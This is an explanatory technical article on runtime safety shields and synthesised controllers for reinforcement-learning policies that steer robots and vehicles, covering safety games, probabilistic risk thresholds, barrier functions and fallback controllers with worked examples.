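# Runtime shields for learned control policies and controllers synthesised from extracted models

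## Learned controllers and two ways to make them safe

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a robot or vehicle by a rule it acquired in trial runs, whereas a conventional controller follows equations an engineer wrote. Engineers use learning when a task is too intricate to spell out, such as getting a humanoid robot across a cluttered room. Training doesn't prove that the network will avoid collisions, and two families of methods try to supply that proof. The first keeps the network as the controller but puts a checked component, called a shield, between it and the motors. The second extracts a simpler model, computes from it a controller that engineers can prove safe, and replaces the network with that controller.

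### The control loop

Both start from the same loop. At each tick of a clock the machine is in some state, which is a list of numbers. The controller reads the state and picks an action, physics turns the two into the next state, and the loop repeats. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, work with a small simulated vehicle that makes a handy example. Its state consists of two position coordinates, a speed and a heading. Its action is a driving or braking force together with a turning rate. In symbols:

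x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x is the state, u the action, w a bounded disturbance such as wind, and f the dynamics. A dynamics model is a description of f, from physics or data. The policy π maps each state to an action, u = π(x), and in this case is a network with two hidden layers.

Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and over many episodes the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. It usually aims to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ·r(t), where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simulated vehicle gets 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 10 for a collision. Until then, it gets small rewards for progress, a penalty for accelerating and a fixed penalty for every step. Each episode starts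 with the obstacles and goal in random positions, and training lasts two million steps.

### What a good average leaves open

The collision penalty makes collisions rarer, but the algorithm optimises the average score, which hardly changes when a disaster is rare enough. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) examined a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training, it still fell in about one episode in 110,000. A crash scores 20 points less than an arrival, so if the vehicle above crashed that rarely, its average score per episode would drop by about 0.0002 points, too little to notice on a training curve.

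Ordinary testing does little better. A tester who starts the humanoid from random positions needs more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took. Gaining confidence that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training, and 36 never fell during the random test, so the test could not rank those 36. A predictor fitted to the failures of earlier, weaker versions found a fall in a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The predictor helps testers find failures faster, but it cannot prove that none remain.

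The humanoid example dates from 2018, and training methods have improved since, but the 1/ε arithmetic does not depend on them. A recent overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still treats safety as more than another term in the reward, because violations can be rare and catastrophic, and can be unacceptable even during training.

Those falls all began from starting positions of the kind the humanoid had trained on. A constraint that was absent from training raises a different problem. A deterministic policy returns the same action whenever its inputs are the same. If those inputs are only the robot's position and speed and the location of the goal, the robot will drive into a crate placed on its usual path, because the crate doesn't change any of them. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) deals with a policy of this kind, and notes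 that keeping to a collision limit at the obstacle size used in training does not guarantee any margin around a larger obstacle.

The new constraint can also be a tighter limit on the system's state. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) took a network that balanced a pendulum under a limit of 90 degrees either side of upright, then tightened the limits on angle and angular velocity to 30. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the unchanged network broke the new limits 41 times. A shield built for the new limits prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

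Richer inputs help a learned policy only up to a point. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a robot whose policy uses a distance field, a map of how far each point is from the nearest obstacle. The real robot reacted to an object introduced partway through a reaching task. But one of the policies tested on hardware reached the goal without contact in only 60 percent of trials, and the camera could not see behind the obstacles.

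An obstacle can also appear in a controller's inputs but be unlike anything in its training. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a real humanoid robot walked between ten pairs of start and goal points in three settings. Without a runtime filter, it hit none of the solid, convex obstacles that resembled its training, but it hit ladders with protruding cardboard tubes twice and tubes hanging at head height four times. With the filter on, it hit nothing but took longer on average to reach the goal in the two unfamiliar settings. These six collisions don't establish a typical collision rate, because the trial was small and the experimenters chose the hanging tubes to be difficult.

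### Staying safe and getting there

The unsafe set is the set of states that the machine must never enter. For the vehicle, it contains every state whose position lies inside an obstacle. Staying out of it takes foresight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no brake will save it. What matters is therefore the safe region, the states from which some choice of actions avoids the unsafe set for ever. For the vehicle, Stolz and colleagues require that

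distance to the obstacle ≥ m·v² / (2F)

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the greatest braking force. With a mass of 1, a force of 2 and a speed of 2, the vehicle must keep at least 1 unit of distance. A proof of safety usually consists in finding an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller once it is inside. If the invariant contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, the proof is done.

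Collision constraints don't require the vehicle to arrive anywhere, so a parked car satisfies all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a requirement as a safety specification if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Avoiding collisions fits that definition. "The vehicle eventually reaches its goal" does not, because a vehicle that has not arrived yet might still do so. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of reaching a target within 30 minutes, since a run that misses the deadline can no longer meet the requirement.

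A reach-avoid task combines both demands by requiring the controller to reach a goal without ever entering the unsafe set. Experiments on such tasks should report collisions and arrivals separately. A shield is naturally suited to avoiding the unsafe set. It can also block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as those that would drain a drone's battery before it reaches its destination. Ensuring that the controller arrives is harder. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the shield would have to take over at some point, and whenever it did, it might be too early, because the policy might have reached the goal without help.

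### Network with shield, or a new controller

With a shield, the loop runs like this:

state → network → proposed action → **shield** → executed action → machine → next state

The shield reads the machine's state and the proposed action. If the action keeps the machine in the safe region, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, the shield substitutes another action, which is called an intervention. The substitute may be the safe action closest to the proposed one, or it may come from a fallback controller, a simple routine, such as full braking, that has been proved safe on some region. A good shield is permissive, meaning that it blocks few safe actions.

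Designers build the shield from a dynamics model and the unsafe set, without looking inside the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining. They also warn against using the shield as an excuse to deploy a primary controller that nobody has confidence in.

The other design has a shorter loop and more work beforehand:

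state → **synthesised controller** → action → machine → next state

Synthesis uses a model to compute a controller that satisfies a given specification on that model. The network is not used at runtime, and some versions of the method never need one. The specification can include the goal, so the proof can cover reaching the goal as well as avoiding unsafe states.

Alshiekh and colleagues object that synthesising a controller requires a model that is both faithful and precise, and that such models are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. A shield can work with a less detailed model. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests leaving out features like temperature and even the destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. A controller that has to deliver the parcel needs the destination in its model. Zhu and colleagues combine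 the two designs by using a program extracted from the network as the fallback controller inside a shield.

Shields descend partly from runtime enforcement, in which a monitor corrects the output of a reactive system (a program that keeps responding to inputs indefinitely) before it can break a specification. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Aerospace engineers arrived at much the same arrangement under the names Simplex and run time assurance, in which a monitor hands control from an unverified primary controller to a verified backup. One such system, with a human pilot as the primary controller, went into service on the F-16 in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how in May 2016 it levelled and pulled up a diving jet whose student pilot had passed out. Present-day filters are more varied. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists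 shields, backup policies, filters that solve a planning problem for every proposed action, and filters based on barrier functions, which keep the state inside a chosen set.

Controller synthesis grew out of formal methods and control theory, where researchers derived controllers from a specification and a model of the environment before neural policies were involved. Shielding has related origins. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places it within supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller can disable actions of a lower-level one.

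### What "extracted model" can mean

Extracted models are of three kinds, and a proof about one kind is not a proof about another. Two kinds describe the plant, which is control engineers' term for the machine under control together with its surroundings. The third describes the policy.

A finite abstraction starts from known equations of the plant. It divides the continuous states into a finite number of cells and records, for each cell and action, which cells may come next. In the drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cells are squares on a city map, and a drone flying north in a south-west wind may end up in the square to the north or the one to the north-east. A guarantee proved on the abstraction carries over to the real plant only if the abstraction includes everything the plant might do. It may also include behaviour the plant cannot produce, but this rules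 out some harmless actions.

When the equations are missing or incomplete, engineers can estimate a dynamics model from recorded motion. Like the equations, this model describes the plant, but it is fitted to a limited sample, so a guarantee drawn from it holds with some probability or up to some error. Engineers can use it in either design. For example, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes safe sets from data and uses them as a shield around any learning algorithm.

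A program that imitates the network describes the policy. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues needed only one line of arithmetic on the angle and the angular velocity. Such a program gives an action for each state but does not predict the next state, so a safety proof for it still needs a dynamics model of the plant. The proof also does not cover the network, which may act differently from the program in some states, so Zhu and colleagues keep a shield running.

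### What can change after training

A new obstacle enlarges the unsafe set but does not change the dynamics. The old model's physics is still correct, but the safe region computed from it may now contain states from which a crash is certain. The tightened pendulum limits are an example of this kind of change.

Worn brakes or a heavier load change a vehicle's dynamics. In the vehicle's stopping formula, reducing the braking force from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the stopping distance. Stolz and colleagues trained five policies with one mass and one set of forces, then varied these and ran each policy for 100 episodes per setting. When the shield kept the original values, the vehicle collided, mostly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. When the shield used the new values, the same policies had no collisions at any setting, although the shield intervened more often with weaker brakes. The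 simulation had no noise and the shield received the exact new values, whereas on a real vehicle someone would first have to measure the wear.

Changed sensing is the hardest of these to guard against from inside the control loop. The obstacles and the physics stay the same, but the state that reaches the controller no longer matches the true one, so a shield or a synthesised controller makes correct calculations from the wrong state. A failed inertial sensor could have caused the F-16 system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers barred it from acting when a supporting subsystem fails. A single event can also combine two changes. The tubes hanging in the humanoid's path were new obstacles, and they were thin enough to give the robot's laser scanner very little to detect.

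## How a shield decides which actions to allow

To keep the machine in the safe region, a shield needs a list of allowed actions for every state. When the model has finitely many states, a short algorithm computes that list exactly.

The algorithm treats control as a game between two players. In each turn the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes possible in the model. The environment is everything the controller cannot choose, such as wind, wheel slip or other vehicles. The controller wins if the machine never enters the unsafe set, and the safe region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does. Because the algorithm plans for the worst case, its guarantee does not depend on how likely each outcome is. This helps when engineers lack the data to estimate probabilities, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes.

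### Solving the safety game

Write F(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the controller takes action a in state s. The computation starts with all states outside the unsafe set. It then deletes every state in which no action is sure to lead back into the remaining set, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing. In symbols:

S₀ = all states outside the unsafe set

Sₖ₊₁ = { s in Sₖ : some action a has F(s, a) ⊆ Sₖ }

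Each round either deletes at least one state or changes nothing, so with finitely many states the process must stop. The remaining set, R, is called a fixed point. Every state in R has an action that is sure to keep the machine in R, so R is invariant under any controller that uses only such actions. From a deleted state, the environment can force the machine into the unsafe set within a limited number of turns. R is therefore the safe region, and the shield's only rule is to allow action a in state s exactly when F(s, a) ⊆ R.

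*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation, but starting from the unsafe states. The algorithm repeatedly adds states from which the environment can force a move into the set built so far. Its running time is linear in the size of the graph of states and transitions.

### A cart and a wall

In one example, a cart on a track of numbered cells has a position x and a speed of 0, 1 or 2. Each action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits, and then x increases by the new speed. Cells 10 and above are unsafe.

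The computation starts with every state in which x is at most 9. At speed 0 the cart can stay put. At speed 1 it can brake and stop in the cell it is in. At speed 2 braking only reduces its speed to 1, so the cart rolls one more cell, and from x = 9 it lands in cell 10. The first round therefore deletes one state, x = 9 at speed 2. The second round deletes nothing, because from every remaining state the cart can stay put or brake and end up in a remaining state. The safe region is x ≤ 9 at speeds 0 and 1, and x ≤ 8 at speed 2.

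These are the shield's decisions in some of the states near the wall:

| State | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 6, speed 2 | allowed, to x = 7, speed 1 | allowed, to x = 8, speed 2 | not available |
| x = 7, speed 2 | allowed, to x = 8, speed 1 | blocked, to x = 9, speed 2 | not available |
| x = 7, speed 1 | allowed, to x = 7, speed 0 | allowed, to x = 8, speed 1 | blocked, to x = 9, speed 2 |
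| x = 9, speed 1 | allowed, to x = 9, speed 0 | blocked, to x = 10 | blocked, to x = 11 |

Suppose the cart is at x = 7 with speed 2 and the network proposes to hold speed. Cell 9 is free, so a filter that checked only the next state for a collision would allow the action. One step later the cart would be at x = 9 with speed 2, where even braking takes it into cell 10. The shield brakes at x = 7 instead, and the cart can still roll to cell 9 and stop there.

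With a top speed of 3, one round of deletions is no longer enough. A cart at x = 7 and speed 3 can brake to x = 9 and speed 2. That state is collision-free, but the first round deletes it, so the second round deletes x = 7 at speed 3.

So far the environment has not affected how the cart moves. If the original cart is on a wet track, it may slide one extra cell in any step in which it moves. The safe region at speed 2 then shrinks to x ≤ 7. The last cell in which the shield lets the cart hold speed 2 moves back from 6 to 4, because from cell 5 the cart might slide to cell 8, which is outside that region.

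Some safety requirements depend on the past as well as the present state. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They translate the requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the time since the last switch, and combine it with the tank model to form a game with 602 states, which the same algorithm solves. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

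### Minimal intervention

A shield that braked the cart at every step would be safe but useless. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimally intervening shield as one that intervenes only when some disturbance could otherwise push the machine out of the region where the shield can guarantee safety.

They connect such shields to the most permissive safety controller. A controller in this sense may offer several actions in each state, and it is a safety controller if the machine stays safe whichever of them it takes. The most permissive one offers every action that any safety controller offers. For a finite model, it is the table that the safety game produces:

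A(s) = { a : F(s, a) ⊆ R }

Their theorem is that every minimally intervening shield is this controller used as a filter. If the proposed action is in A(s), the shield passes it on, and if not, it substitutes an action from A(s). The proof is that an action outside A(s) might lead to a violation, because otherwise adding it would give a more permissive controller, and that an action inside A(s) is safe, so replacing it would be an unnecessary intervention.

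The theorem requires a single most permissive controller. Safety requirements have one because the actions that different safe controllers allow can be combined. If two controllers each keep the machine safe, a policy may switch between them at will, since every step ends in a state from which at least one of them can keep the machine safe. Corsi and colleagues note that requirements such as eventually reaching a goal lack this property. One controller might go round a pillar on the left and another on the right, and each would reach the goal, but a policy that kept switching between them could stay in front of the pillar forever.

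The theorem also implies that, for pure safety, the same computation produces both shields and synthesised controllers. Picking one allowed action in each state gives a safe controller with no network in it, such as one that always brakes the cart. The network's role is to choose allowed actions that accomplish the task.

Corsi and colleagues, who use the theorem to recombine shields at runtime, replace a disallowed action with the closest allowed one. They point out that this guarantees nothing about long-run performance and that choosing the best substitute is an unsolved problem. When the model is a coarse abstraction, the controller is the most permissive one only for that abstraction.

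### Before or after the choice

A shield can use the table in two places in the control loop. A pre-shield gives the policy the list A(s) before each decision, and the policy chooses from it. A post-shield waits for the policy's choice and corrects it if it isn't on the list. (Corsi and colleagues use the same two words for shielding during training and shielding during deployment, which is a different distinction.)

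Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must be able to accept a list of which actions are allowed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions versions of two common methods, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, that take forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shielding works with any policy, including a trained network that has no such input. Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

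When a post-shield replaces the network's proposed action during training, the reward that follows belongs to the replacement. For example, if the network proposes to hold speed and the shield brakes, the reward belongs to braking. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner either punish the rejected proposal or give it the same reward as braking. With either method, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. A fixed shield doesn't stop learning algorithms from converging, because the shield and the machine together act as one environment for the learner. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in that one.

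### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of simulated task. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing that shield took 2 seconds, and computing one for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards.

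For a simulated car driving round a block, the policy was a network with three hidden layers that received the car's position and heading. The shield used a much cruder input, which recorded on which side the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and took 2 seconds to synthesise. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the network received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Shielding left the score about the same and prevented all violations of the two rules on when the submarine had to surface and when it must not. The water-tank shield took less than a second to compute, and learners reached the best policy sooner with it.

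Learning was faster partly because, whenever the shield rejected a proposed action in the grid worlds, the learner could update its estimates for at least two actions at once. In the larger grid, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the shortest route. Synthesis times were short because the shields had little to model. The grid-world models were also exact, which is impossible for a model of a physical robot.

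### When nothing is certain to be safe

A shield that assumes the worst case is too restrictive if a component can fail at any time. Suppose the cart's brakes fail one time in ten and leave its speed unchanged. In the worst case they fail every time, so no moving cart is safe, and the shield would never let a stationary cart move.

A probabilistic shield puts a limit on risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually entering the unsafe set if the machine takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

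risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

To calculate an action's risk, the shield multiplies the probability P of each possible next state s′ by m(s′), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′, and adds up the results. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield allows the least risky one.

For the cart with unreliable brakes, take δ = 0.05. At x = 8 and speed 2, the cart has to brake successfully twice in a row, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. At x = 6 and speed 2, holding speed leads to that state, so its risk is also 0.19, while braking has a risk of about 0.02. The shield therefore allows only braking there, although with perfect brakes it would have allowed both. A failed brake can leave the cart at x = 7 and speed 2, where even braking has a risk of about 0.11. No action meets the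 threshold there, so the shield brakes, which has the lowest risk.

Engineers often calculate risk only over a limited number of steps, called the horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that an event with a small probability at every step will almost surely happen if the machine runs forever, so a shield without a horizon would become nearly as strict as a worst-case one. The horizon might be the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

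### Computing the shield at runtime

Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of states, so a table that covers all of them soon becomes impractical. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute risks only for states that the machine may reach soon. Their example is a service robot that chooses its direction only at junctions. While the robot travels down a corridor, the shield builds a small model of what could follow each choice at the next junction, including other agents' possible movements, and calculates the risks before the robot arrives.

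The shield uses a relative threshold, allowing an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. At δ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and smaller values allow more. The robot always has at least one permitted action.

They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which a snake chooses a direction at each crossing and must not run into its opponent or itself. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every measured computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. For comparison, they cite an earlier shield for a similar setting that took about six hours to compute in advance with a horizon of 10. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon and has no upper limit, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction if the answer is late.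 This rules out tasks that need a decision at every instant.

With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a snake trained and run without a shield. In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the relative threshold with an absolute one that blocked actions with a risk above 0.01. This strict threshold kept the snake away from apples whenever collecting them carried a slight risk of collision, which gave its opponent time to win by eating its own apples.

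Könighofer and colleagues also found that training with a shield did not teach a network to act safely without one. In 1,000 games without a shield, a network trained without one won 870, while a network trained with one won only 698. A learner that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action has little reason to avoid it. Penalising the learner 100 points for every blocked action raised the figure to 776 at best. With a shield, all the networks won between 906 and 925 games. The network trained without a shield won 913 of them, so in this game an engineer could have added a shield only after training and won almost as many games.

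### What a risk threshold guarantees

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Markov decision processes, models that assign a probability to each outcome of an action. In one of its examples, a machine chooses twice between a harmless action and a risky one with a 10 percent chance of disaster. A final stretch then carries another 10 percent chance, whatever the machine chose. If the limit for the whole run is 20 percent, the machine can take one risky action, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, but not two, which would raise the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent.

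A threshold of 0.2 on each action allows both risky actions, because each has a risk of 0.19 when followed by the safest possible behaviour. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold, but their rule would allow both actions. For thresholds above zero, their guarantee applies to each decision, not to the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness and accepts it, on the grounds that shields which remember past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

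Memory alone does not solve the problem either. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states on which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already respects it. A robot that enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability illustrates their argument. Each corridor offers a harmless action and a reckless one that ends in a certain crash, and the limit is 50 percent. A policy that is reckless in only one corridor, whether left or right, respects the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always crashes.

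When the robot enters the left corridor and proposes the reckless action, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done on the right, because the robot didn't go there in this run. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only on the left. If it allows the action, it has to block recklessness on the right, which interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only there. Unlike under absolute safety, combining the actions allowed by acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one, so no single most permissive controller can serve as a filter. With a limit of exactly zero, the conflict disappears and the original guarantee returns.

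Designers therefore have to choose between guaranteeing the limit and never disturbing an acceptable policy. An optimistic shield adds up the avoidable risk that the policy has taken so far and intervenes only when the sum exceeds the allowance. It never disturbs an acceptable policy, but it can't guarantee the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches that the run didn't take. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as an absolute shield. Heck and colleagues propose a compromise, the saturated shield, which keeps to the limit but couldn't allow anything more without breaking it. In the corridor example, one saturated shield allows reckless actions on the left and another allows them on the right.

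An algorithm can approximate such shields step by step. It starts from the strictest shield, adds a choice that a policy has made to the permitted ones, recomputes the worst-case probability of disaster, and keeps the permission only if the result is within the limit. The choices can come from logged runs or accumulate during operation. In the second case, the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield mid-episode would break the guarantee, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

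The choice of shield made a large difference to the results for a simulated delivery drone. The drone's policy chose actions for their reward without regard to safety, and the limit on the probability of disaster was 20 percent.

| Shield | Probability of disaster | Share of the policy's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
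| Step by step, during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Step by step, from logged runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The threshold shield never intervened, and the drone stayed over the limit. It did worse in a power-management task, where it again allowed every action and the probability of failure stayed at 47.9 percent, against a limit of 1 percent. The step-by-step shields kept within the limit in both tasks but needed more computation. On the drone model, which has 1,859 states, the version that learns during operation answered about 700 queries a second, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield, and used over 400 megabytes of extra memory. These results assume that the model's probabilities are correct. The share of allowed actions is also only a proxy for performance, since it doesn't measure how many parcels the drone delivered.

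### Current tools

Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that attaches probabilistic shields to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement-learning environments. Until recently, anyone who wanted such a shield had to parse the output of a command-line program and write the connecting code by hand. With TempestPy, the user supplies a model, a safety property, a threshold and a function that translates the policy's observations into states of the model. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, stores the values and then applies them as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

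In one demonstration, an agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways. Over five training runs per setting, agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell throughout training. In a second grid, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent was caught more and more often and never learned to avoid it.

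The library generates models automatically only for its own family of grid worlds. An engineer has to write any other model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as a formidable challenge. The library also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Other shielding methods can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though real applications may need far more. A robot whose position and speed are real numbers has infinitely many states, so its designers must either divide them into cells or use another kind of shield, such as one based on barrier functions.

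## Shields for continuous states and actions

Dividing a vehicle's state space into cells quickly produces too many cells. At 100 intervals per variable, a car with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading has 100 million cells. A drone that flies in a vertical plane has six state variables (two coordinates, two velocities, a tilt angle and its rate of change) and so has a trillion cells.

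Cells also make the model less precise, because two states in one cell can end up in different cells after the same action. A worst-case shield has to allow for both outcomes. Narrower cells reduce this imprecision, but halving their width multiplies their number by 16 for the car and by 64 for the drone. Continuous actions add another difficulty. A braking force can take any value up to the maximum, so a shield can't test every value individually.

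*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on shields that give hard guarantees. It reports that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes the safe region from the equations of motion, becomes infeasible beyond four state variables. Many practical shields therefore use only a part of the safe region in which they can check actions quickly.

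### Barrier functions

A barrier function, h, gives every state a number. The number is zero or more in the states that the shield accepts and negative in all others, including every unsafe state. The shield permits an action if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state)

Here γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1, sets the fraction of its safety margin that the machine may use up in one step. It is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning. If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, because each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − γ of it. The accepted states therefore form an invariant set, and the shield needs one inequality per step instead of a table.

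For their simulated vehicle, Stolz and colleagues turn the stopping formula into a barrier function:

h = distance to the obstacle − m·v² / (2F)

The subtracted term is the braking distance. A car of mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy of ½·m·v², and a braking force F removes F joules of it per metre, so the car stops after m·v²/(2F) metres. A 1,000 kg car at 10 m/s with 5,000 newtons of braking force needs 1,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 15 metres ahead, h = 5, so the car can travel another 5 metres at this speed before it has to brake fully.

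If the shield checks the car every 0.1 seconds, the next value of h depends on the action:

| Action | Next speed (m/s) | Next distance (m) | Next h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate with 2,000 N | 10.20 | 13.99 | 3.59 |
| Hold speed | 10.00 | 14.00 | 4.00 |
| Brake with 2,470 N | 9.75 | 14.01 | 4.50 |
| Brake with 5,000 N | 9.50 | 14.03 | 5.00 |

With γ = 1, the next value has to be at least 0, so the shield permits all four actions. With γ = 0.2 it has to be at least 4, which rules out accelerating, and with γ = 0.1 it has to be at least 4.5, which also rules out holding speed. A small γ makes the car brake early and gently, whereas γ = 1 lets it keep driving until only full braking is enough.

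When the network proposes a forbidden action, the shield executes the permitted action closest to it. Engineers call this projection. At γ = 0.1, a network that proposes to accelerate gets a braking force of about 2,470 newtons instead. If the car can also steer, it has more ways to comply, because v in the formula is only the speed towards the obstacle and turning away reduces it. The vehicle in Stolz and colleagues' simulation has ten obstacles, so at every step its shield solves

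minimise ‖u − π(x)‖ subject to hᵢ(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·hᵢ(x) for every obstacle i

When the inequalities are linear in the action u, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. A turning vehicle does not move linearly, so the researchers approximate each inequality with a linear one and tighten it by a margin that covers the approximation error.

Projection only works if every accepted state has at least one permitted action. Suppose an engineer left out the braking term and used the distance alone as h. A car travelling at 10 m/s, one metre from a wall, would have h = 1 and count as safe. Even with full braking, it would be 2.5 centimetres from the wall after 0.1 seconds and would hit it in the next step. No action would then satisfy the inequality, so the shield would have nothing to execute. With the braking term, the car one metre from the wall has h = −9, and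 a working shield would have kept it out of that state. If the car is heading straight for the obstacle and h is at least 0, the shield can always permit full braking, because each metre travelled while braking shortens both the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance by a metre, so h stays the same.

With several obstacles, an action has to satisfy all the inequalities at once. Two barrier functions can conflict even if each permits some action on its own, for instance if one requires a left turn and the other a right turn.

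For a car among fixed obstacles, a suitable h can be based on the physics of braking. For other machines, finding a suitable h is the hard part. Krasowski and colleagues note that the time to compute one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make the search harder. They also found that small rounding errors could leave the solver without a solution, so a projecting shield needs a fallback.

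### Fallback shields

A fallback shield replaces the barrier function with a controller that can bring the machine to a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely. For a car among fixed obstacles, full braking will do. At every step, the shield goes through three operations:

1. It predicts where the proposed action would take the machine by the next step.
2. From there, it simulates the fallback controller until the machine reaches a state in which it can stay safe, such as a standstill.
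3. If no predicted state is unsafe, it executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback controller's action.

Suppose the same car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from the obstacle, and the network proposes to accelerate with 2,000 newtons. After 0.1 seconds the car would have 13.99 metres left and need 10.4 to stop, so the shield lets it accelerate. Now suppose the car is travelling at the same speed but is 10.5 metres away, and the network proposes to hold that speed. After 0.1 seconds the car would have 9.5 metres left and need 10 to stop, so the shield brakes instead, and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

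The proof is by induction. If the shield accepts an action, it has just checked that the fallback controller can recover from the next state. If it rejects the action, the fallback controller can still recover from the present state, because the shield checked this at the previous step. The proof therefore assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state and that the shield predicts the next state correctly.

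Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding, published in 2021, belongs to this family and is named for its use of a model to look ahead. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe it as a shield for an already trained network, with a fallback controller that takes over when the network's action fails the check. Bastani demonstrated it on a cart balancing a pole and on the bicycle model, a simplified description of a car. Neither had random disturbances, so each proposed action had only one possible future under the fallback controller, and one simulation was enough to check it.

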